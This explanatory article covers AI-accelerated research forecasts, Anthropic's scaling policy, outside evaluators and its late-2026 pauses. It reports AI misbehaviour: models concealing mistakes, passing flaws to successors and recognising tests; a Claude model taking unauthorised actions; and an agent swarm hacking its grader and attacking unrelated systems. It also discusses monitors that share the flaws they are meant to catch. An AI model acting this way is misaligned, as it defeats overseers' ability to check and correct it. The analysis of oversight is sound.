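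His other evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting as a leading AI laboratory. Its new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. If better internal AI had given Anthropic and OpenAI a compounding advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This counts against the idea that whichever company leads today will keep extending its lead. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because DeepMind's researchers use AI too, and all the laboratories could be accelerating at a similar rate. The leading laboratories may also have better models that they have not released.

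Revenue is another possible check. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Slower growth would not refute METR, because customers can take time to find uses for better models, but it also does not support a doubling in the models' practical value.

### A faster pace without an explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to keep improving but doubts that software can set off a long explosion, such as ten years of progress in six months, without more chips and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

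The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought even Erdil's odds were high enough to require serious planning. Few people would board an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and a government can likewise decide whether to prepare for an intelligence explosion without knowing if the probability is 15 or 55 per cent.

Tadepalli also argues that METR's estimate, even if exactly right, gives many people with later forecasts little reason to change their minds. METR studied AI's effect on AI research, which is relevant to when a SAR might arrive. These people already accept that AI research may be automated, but they expect progress elsewhere to stall because AI companies cannot quickly collect data on other kinds of work. METR did not examine that question.

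Kokotajlo expects such limits to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all the research, because he thinks it will find ways for models to learn flexibly from less data. He may be right, but this is a prediction about what automated researchers would discover. The AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI depends on this prediction much more than its forecast for a SAR does.

### Slow institutions

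On the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counted major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal".

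In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulation and partly because new drugs can be dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who only point them out. They would instead ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations, and what prevents that now.

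They also doubt that much can be inferred about recursive self-improvement from coding and other checkable tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In a test by Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers rejected the AI agents' research. STABL plans to repeat tests like this regularly with newer models.

Much of this is compatible with the short forecasts. A model that could do all white-collar work would meet the definition of TED-AI even if law firms and hospitals took a decade to adopt it. The argument about institutions therefore applies mainly to economic and social effects. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, whose scenario begins inside an AI company that already uses its own agents for everything and doesn't need the rest of society to adopt them. For dangers of that kind, Kapoor and colleagues recommend work on alignment and on resilience,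 which they consider the most neglected defence.

Forecasters' records also give some reason for caution about predictions of AI's consequences. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so a good record of predicting capabilities is becoming a less reliable guide to who will predict the outcome well.

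### How independent the revisions are

When several respected people shorten their forecasts in the same month, they may be reacting to the same evidence. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote on 17 November that he had already begun to shorten his own forecasts after early November's events, and that Christiano's interview had added "further fuel". Mowshowitz presents Christiano's new predictions as one of the main reactions to METR's report. To the extent that Mowshowitz is right, Häggström was partly counting the report twice.

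Counting the same evidence twice can distort a forecast considerably. Suppose someone gives a SAR in 2027 a 20 per cent chance, then reads METR's report and judges its findings three times more likely if a SAR is coming that year than if it isn't. Their probability should rise to 43 per cent. If they then hear that a famous researcher is alarmed, and count this as separate evidence of equal strength, it rises to 69 per cent. If the researcher's alarm came entirely from the report, the probability should have stayed at 43 per cent. An expert's interpretation is some evidence in itself, but much weaker evidence than a new measurement.

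The AI Futures Project's methods overlap too. The full model uses METR's estimate directly, and other methods extrapolate Anthropic's scores, its staff's reports or its automation figures. Todd used the same automation figures, so his agreement with the group adds little independent support. An error in Anthropic's records could bias nearly all of these forecasts in the same direction, and outsiders would have trouble finding it because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

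Some evidence comes from elsewhere. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models and found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research, although they also work at METR. OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's recovery are more independent, and Tadepalli reads both as signs of a smaller effect. He also calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric", arguing that anyone who would bring a forecast forward by two years on learning that progress had doubled should have been ready to push it back if METR had found hardly any acceleration.

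### What each side expects in 2027

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will take over all AI research during 2027, and expects superintelligence soon afterwards. If Todd's extrapolation is right, Claude should be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and can control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Because Erdil also expects large advances, impressive new models alone would not show that Kokotajlo was right.

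The acceleration factor would be more informative. If AI has given research a single large boost, Anthropic's pace should settle at around twice its old level. If progress is compounding, the factor should keep rising, and a value of 3 or 4 by late 2027 would be hard to explain without compounding. Anthropic would also have to publish how much research compute it had added, since under Tadepalli's explanation more compute could raise the factor without compounding.

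Christiano gives a year without superintelligence about a two-in-three chance even if nobody slows down, so that outcome would be weak evidence against his view. It would be stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's. For Kapoor and colleagues, the results of the repeated research tests will matter most. If expert reviewers begin to accept papers that agents have produced on their own, the gap between checkable and open-ended work is closing. Their claim about institutions would need a different test, such as whether hospitals, courts and companies change their procedures as fast as the models improve.

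## What Anthropic's policy requires once the threshold is met

Once the acceleration threshold is met, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing risk assessments and, in some circumstances, to having outsiders review them. Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research. The company promises to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. Most of the protective measures are goals, which Anthropic can revise.

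### Why faster research is a safety problem

The faster AI models help build and check their successors, the harder it is for people to follow the work. Anthropic warned in its amended S-1, in a passage Zinner quotes, that some of its processes may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". For example, an agent might run a hundred experiments overnight and recommend a change to the next model's training. A researcher can read the agent's summary in ten minutes, but repeating the key experiments might take a week. If a new recommendation arrives every morning, the researcher has to accept most of them without checking them.

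A flaw can also pass from one model to the next. Developers can use models to write training data, grade other models' answers and analyse safety tests. A model that tends to conceal its mistakes could therefore pass that tendency to its successor and make the successor look safer than it is. Anthropic treats this as a danger even if the model does it inadvertently. It expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where models have the most opportunity to affect how their successors are trained and evaluated for safety.

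Outside scrutiny also lags because Anthropic publishes a risk report only every three to six months. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly assessed. The analysis is due within 30 days of that determination, not within 30 days of researchers starting to use the model.

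### Commitments, goals and plans

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. Many sentences in Anthropic's own list for automated research begin "We will", but according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Many of the items come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that Anthropic first set in February 2026. Anthropic describes these targets as goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will openly grade its progress against them. It can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to reach it.

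| Measure | Kind of promise | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central records of critical AI development, with AI helping to review them | Goal for 1 January 2027 | Not reported complete |
| Experimental security projects | Goal for 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", by Anthropic's account |
| Wider security improvements | Goal for 1 July 2027 | Not reported complete |
| Automated investigation of attacks that misuse Claude | Goal for 1 January 2027 | Not reported complete |
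| Systematic alignment assessments | Plan; Anthropic has retired the dated goal | Assessments continue, but one routine check has stopped |
| Internal testing of safeguards that outperforms outside testers | Goal for 1 January 2027 | Met early, for safeguards against biological weapons |
| Risk report every three to six months | Commitment | Next report due by February 2027 |
| Outside review of risk reports | Commitment in some cases, otherwise an aim | METR reviewed parts of the August report |

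Anthropic wrote in the Roadmap that AI might plausibly reach this threshold "as soon as early 2027", and that it expected to have achieved most of the goals by then. It announced its determination seven weeks before the start of 2027. On 24 November the Roadmap showed no changes since 19 October, so Anthropic had not brought any of the dates forward in response.

#### Records of development work

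Of the planned measures, record-keeping is the most relevant to the worry that people will lose track of AI-led research. Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps comprehensive logs of all its critical development work and has AI search them. The AI would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

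Once a problem came to light, investigators could use the logs to reconstruct what happened. Catching the problem earlier depends on the AI that reads the logs, because there would be too much material for people to read. If the reviewing model shares a flaw with the model it reviews, it may miss the behaviour it is supposed to report.

#### Security research

Anthropic's experimental security projects are meant for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers might try to steal or tamper with its models. In one, the company prototyped how its work would run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. It had moved the deadline from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. In May it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built test environments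 to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, but it had not focused on the physical protections that would go with it.

The other project checks that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This could expose an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced a model. Anthropic reports that a prototype runs on its live systems, and that the related signing of internal model traffic has revealed one rare, harmless fault. Both projects produced the working prototypes that the goals asked for, but these do not show that the company could withstand a determined attack by a state.

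#### Alignment assessments

The alignment goal was due on 1 October. Anthropic retired it on 19 October, having met some parts better than others. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of former targets, the company assesses its models against the Constitution and includes evidence from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, in all recent system cards. It also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended.

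Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. A later run also found nothing. Dropping a check that adds no information is reasonable, but this one looked only for problems "that Claude itself can detect". A clean result would therefore be least informative about flaws Claude cannot detect, which are the ones most likely to survive from one model to the next. Behavioural tests have a related weakness. Anthropic acknowledged in the August risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

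Anthropic says it is still considering which goals work best for alignment. For now, its only specific alignment commitment is to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among the company's plans, but Anthropic has published no deadline for them.

#### Testing the safeguards

Anthropic's best-documented success is in testing the filters that stop people from using Claude to make weapons. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around such filters, and wanted an internal method that worked at least as well as all the outsiders combined. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human attempts on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one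 to two days, while the outside testers had weeks or months.

This is a direct comparison with people, which the other goals lack, though Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the results. It also concerns what customers can get Claude to do, and better filters on the public product would do little to reveal whether a model doing research inside the company was making undetected mistakes.

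### Risk reports and the gap in outside review

The policy's firmest requirement is that Anthropic publish risk reports. In them, Anthropic must give its reasoning on each kind of danger, discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Where relevant, it must also discuss whether it meets the standards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic could therefore fall short of those standards without breaking the policy, as long as it disclosed the shortfall.

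The policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. But when Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, it based that determination on future models and the overall rate of progress. The next report could therefore cover only models that Anthropic does not consider highly capable, in which case the policy, read literally, would not require an outside review.

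Other parts of the policy make that outcome less likely. Anthropic lists outside review among its plans for this threshold and says it is working towards making comprehensive reviews a regular practice. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand one. METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research even though Anthropic had judged that no model had crossed the threshold.

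When the compulsory rule applies, outside reviewers must collectively see every section of the report, with nothing removed except for legal reasons. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They must also say whether Anthropic's reasons for its public redactions are good. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to its board and asks for their public comments within 30 days. METR's reviews of the August report, which were not subject to that timetable, came out on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report.

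### What Anthropic recommends for everyone

The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, enough to resist most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

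The developer should also show that its staff, including the chief executive, could not cause a catastrophe by misusing the models, even with the highest level of access. Finally, it should show that its models have not picked up dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By this stage AI may have done much of the safety analysis, so Anthropic recommends that developers carefully consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

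Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. But every developer can make this argument, and if each continues because the others might, nobody pauses, even if all would prefer to. Anthropic's preferred solution is for third parties, probably governments, to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

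### When Anthropic would have to delay

An appendix to the policy contains the only promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back development and deployment in two cases:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have another. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
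- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of that kind. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. If a careless rival is two months behind, the first promise does not apply because Anthropic has a close competitor, and the second does not apply because that competitor is careless. Anthropic could then continue without making the strong safety argument it recommends for everyone. This is the situation in which people worry most about AI companies cutting corners.

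In such a case, the policy makes it harder for Anthropic to continue but leaves the company free to decide either way. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that other developers create risks anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy.

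Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. The first promise includes the words "will imminently develop", so a forecast could be enough to trigger a delay. The November determination might satisfy the condition about Anthropic's own models, but the company would still need clear evidence that it was alone.

### Human control over the design of new models

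Anthropic went further in its amended S-1 than in the policy, telling investors that it was considering changes to the policy, including a requirement for people to approve certain research decisions. It also wrote that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design successive models without meaningful human supervision.

The second statement comes closer to a limit on recursive self-improvement than anything in version 3.4. But it is an expectation in a list of risks, and the company could revise it if it became more confident in Claude. "Meaningful" could also describe anything from a researcher checking each important experiment to an executive signing off on a summary.

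A rule requiring approval would turn part of that expectation into a procedure. Its value would depend on which decisions it covered and how much time people had to understand them. Anthropic's employment study found that human attention was already the bottleneck in its work with agents. If agents propose changes faster than anyone can examine them, staff will either slow the research down or approve changes they do not understand, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to approve them anyway. Requiring approval for a few hard-to-reverse decisions, such as starting a large training run, would be easier to sustain than requiring it for every experiment.

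### Standing access for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto what they published. Anthropic was also using the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

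METR's terms for the assessment of acceleration were better than its earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a review that METR agreed to before the announcement. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or blocked it, though it removed nothing. For the assessment of acceleration, METR saw far more, but the redactions were much heavier. Greater access makes evaluators' conclusions better informed, but it does not necessarily mean that the public learns more, because evaluators who learn more secrets have more that they cannot publish.

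Standing access also reduces the delay in outside scrutiny more than periodic reports do. An evaluator inside the company can notice within days that researchers are using a new model differently, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished report sees only what Anthropic chose to include. The policy's rules on outside review do not require standing access. Anthropic offered it separately, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to embedded evaluators. The company plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

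### Whether the policy binds Anthropic

Critics object that the policy never specifies a point at which Anthropic must stop, and that Anthropic itself decides whether it has complied. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sympathised with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance, but thought it a bad sign that the company could not name any. In his reading, Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He wrote that the company promises to make a good argument for safety, but also decides what counts as a good argument.

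Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose consent is not required. Anthropic can wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. Since July, Anthropic has only had to show completely unredacted risk reports to 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read them.

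The policy does constrain Anthropic in less direct ways. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound. Because the text and its revisions are public, critics can see when the company weakens a promise. These measures make the policy harder to ignore, but Anthropic can still amend it.

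Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has mainly answered by pointing to the company's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his October reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. These examples are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles, but they concern who may use its models and when. A company can delay a release and still use the model for its own research, which is the activity this threshold is about.

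In his November essay, Amodei argued that a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make AI safe. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That statement is clearer than anything in the policy, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and he gave no test result or event that would change their minds.

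Amodei published the essay on 30 November, the same day the company paused general releases of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). He announced in the essay that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but take further steps only if the whole industry did. The waiting period is a modest exception. Amodei called it an experiment and said he hoped to formalise such steps over time.

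Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. The waits could still be useful if Anthropic uses them to test each new model before it influences the next one, and is willing to extend them when the tests find something wrong.

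## Calls to slow down and the pause in new releases

For months before its November warning, Anthropic had argued that AI developers should slow down together. In June it called for keeping a pause possible, and in September its chief executive asked companies to pace their work. By 30 November it had held back some of its own models. Meanwhile, its researchers kept using AI to improve AI, the activity the warning was about.

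### From a possible pause to a slower pace

The June proposal accompanied Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude was doing. The company wanted to preserve the option of a coordinated pause in which each developer could verify that the others had stopped. It didn't offer to stop alone because it thought less cautious developers would carry on. Verification matters because a company that pauses loses ground immediately and gets the intended safety benefit only if its rivals pause too.

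Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who has advised Meta, said a global pause would have seemed "totally non-credible" until recently. The Executive Brief, a news digest, reports that he was still sceptical about how a pause would work for Chinese companies or open-source models. He suggested that a narrower agreement might be possible, such as slowing the release of models to consumers separately from their development.

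In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, of virtue signalling and of naivety about China. They also asked why the industry needed the government to stop work it could stop itself.

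Anthropic was less inclined to slow down in August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) contrasts it with OpenAI, which had just added safety practices because its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. At the start of September, however, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

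In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Seven weeks later, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. The two statements don't conflict, because Amodei was describing the whole industry and gave no figure, but the chief executive was much more definite than his company.

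His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the grader evaluating it. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The two reasons are connected because faster progress leaves less time to correct such behaviour before models can do serious harm.

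Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

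Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei noted that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can violate competition law. He also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

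### The law Amodei proposed

In Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
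- Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government would be able to slow frontier development when capabilities ran ahead of safety.

These rules would cover the companies' internal work. Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for models on sale, and in June Amodei wanted the government to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A law limited to releases would not address the danger that Anthropic described to investors, which arises when a company uses a model for its own research.

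Amodei proposes the waiting period because it is hard to say where recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins. AI companies have used models for years for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt the other extreme, which he calls "full RSI", with no human intervention or understanding. An inspector could more easily check how long a company had waited than whether its staff had understood the work. But the law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

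For the fifth element, Amodei considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research or block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause was warranted.

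The AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. A regulator can count chips without judging whether a company's safety argument is sound. But a cap would slow a careful company as much as a careless one, so it lacks the incentive that Amodei wants.

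Amodei also opposed using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter laws or to weaken companies' liability for harm they cause by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both, though he criticises much of the rest of the essay. These positions count against the accusation of self-interest, because a company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would have good reason to ask for the opposite.

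### What Anthropic held back

Amodei announced several restrictions at once, and news reports sometimes ran them together.

| What Anthropic restricted | Which models | For how long | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | New frontier models | No fixed period | Misuse classifiers good enough for more capable models |
| Pretraining | The next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
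| Full use inside the company | One frontier model | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use in research to improve future models | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days after training | The end of the 14 days, though Anthropic may lengthen the period |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused" general releases, so the pause began before he disclosed it on 30 November. He didn't name the models in that passage, but he said some launches had slipped. The pause applies to new models, not those customers already had. A pause on "general" releases would still allow Anthropic to give a new model to a few selected customers.

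Misuse classifiers are filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, such as a cyberattack. Anthropic found that its own classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. The release pause therefore lasts until Anthropic decides they have improved enough.

The six-week pause applies to pretraining. CyberScoop applied it to the release, but *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) both treat pretraining and the release separately. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a model that Anthropic starts training in January would not be ready for release until well into 2027.

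Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but moving senior staff is a real sacrifice for a company in a race.

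Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was also setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replacing outside software with its own, and cleaning the data and practice tasks it uses for training. Cleaning the training material could help prevent a flaw from passing into the next model, which a filter on the finished model cannot do.

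### Why research can continue during the pause

Anthropic's researchers can use a model before its release, so a release pause needn't stop them from using it to write code, run experiments and design its successor. The pause could help them a little, because chips that would have served the new model to customers are free for other work. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how quickly the company is advancing, since they can't test an unreleased model.

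The delay to pretraining slows research more, but by less than six weeks. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not paused smaller-scale research, so it would recover part of the lost time, though "far from all" of it. Researchers can keep improving training methods while the large run is delayed.

The size of this effect depends on how fast software is improving. Suppose the run would take 90 days and training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the field. After a six-week wait, training is about 24 per cent more efficient, so the same model takes about 73 days to train and arrives 25 days late instead of 42. If software improves 2.5 times as fast, as Cotra infers for Anthropic, training is about 70 per cent more efficient after the wait, the run takes 53 days, and the model arrives five days late. This calculation assumes that every improvement found in small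 experiments works in the large run and that moving staff to safety work does not slow the research. Both assumptions understate the delay, so Amodei's "far from all" may still be right.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each measure would delay advanced AI. The six-week pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait for every new model throughout the take-off would postpone a Superhuman AI Researcher (AI that can take over AI research) by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends for the law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

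The exact figures deserve little weight, since METR's estimate of the speed-up had less than a 4 per cent chance under this group's model. The comparison between the measures is more useful. A wait before each new model can join the research interrupts the feedback loop in every cycle, whereas a single delay to training interrupts it once. Anthropic's shorter restriction could therefore slow the acceleration more than the better-publicised six-week delay, but only if the company continues it beyond the experimental stage.

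### The charge of inconsistency

Amodei published his September essay while METR's staff were at Anthropic examining its data. Two months later, they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Chan and Huamani contrasted this finding with his calls to slow down. Anthropic's October filing made the contrast stronger, because Mowshowitz had found in it both a business plan built on recursive self-improvement and a reluctance to slow down alone.

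Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its share offering, and some argued that it had pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

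METR's finding does not in itself show hypocrisy, because METR measured progress since October 2025, mostly before the September essay, and the models in its data came from even earlier research. Amodei also gave the acceleration as his reason for wanting to slow down. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and that the accelerating speed of progress "within the AI industry" was why Amodei had called for pacing (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

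That wording spreads responsibility rather widely. By METR's benchmark estimates, which may not treat all companies alike, Anthropic was speeding up more than the field as a whole (1.9 against 1.4). Anthropic contributed to the problem Amodei described at least as much as it suffered from it.

The charge is stronger against what Anthropic did after September. It let in evaluators, but it also released Claude Mythos 5.2, sold $81 billion of shares and told investors that it expected its pace to meet the threshold. The announcement of the training delay came eleven weeks after the first essay. The company did more than talk during the year, and the sacrifices it made included several weeks of paused training in the summer. But its delays have so far been short, and it has chosen the length of each.

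Future measurements could show whether Anthropic is pacing itself. If it is, its acceleration factor should stop rising even as its AI tools improve. Six weeks is too short to change a yearly average noticeably, so finding out depends on what the company does in 2027 and whether it publishes the factor.

### The reply about competitors

Amodei argues that Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone, because other American companies are close behind and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He prefers what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it. To encourage this, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

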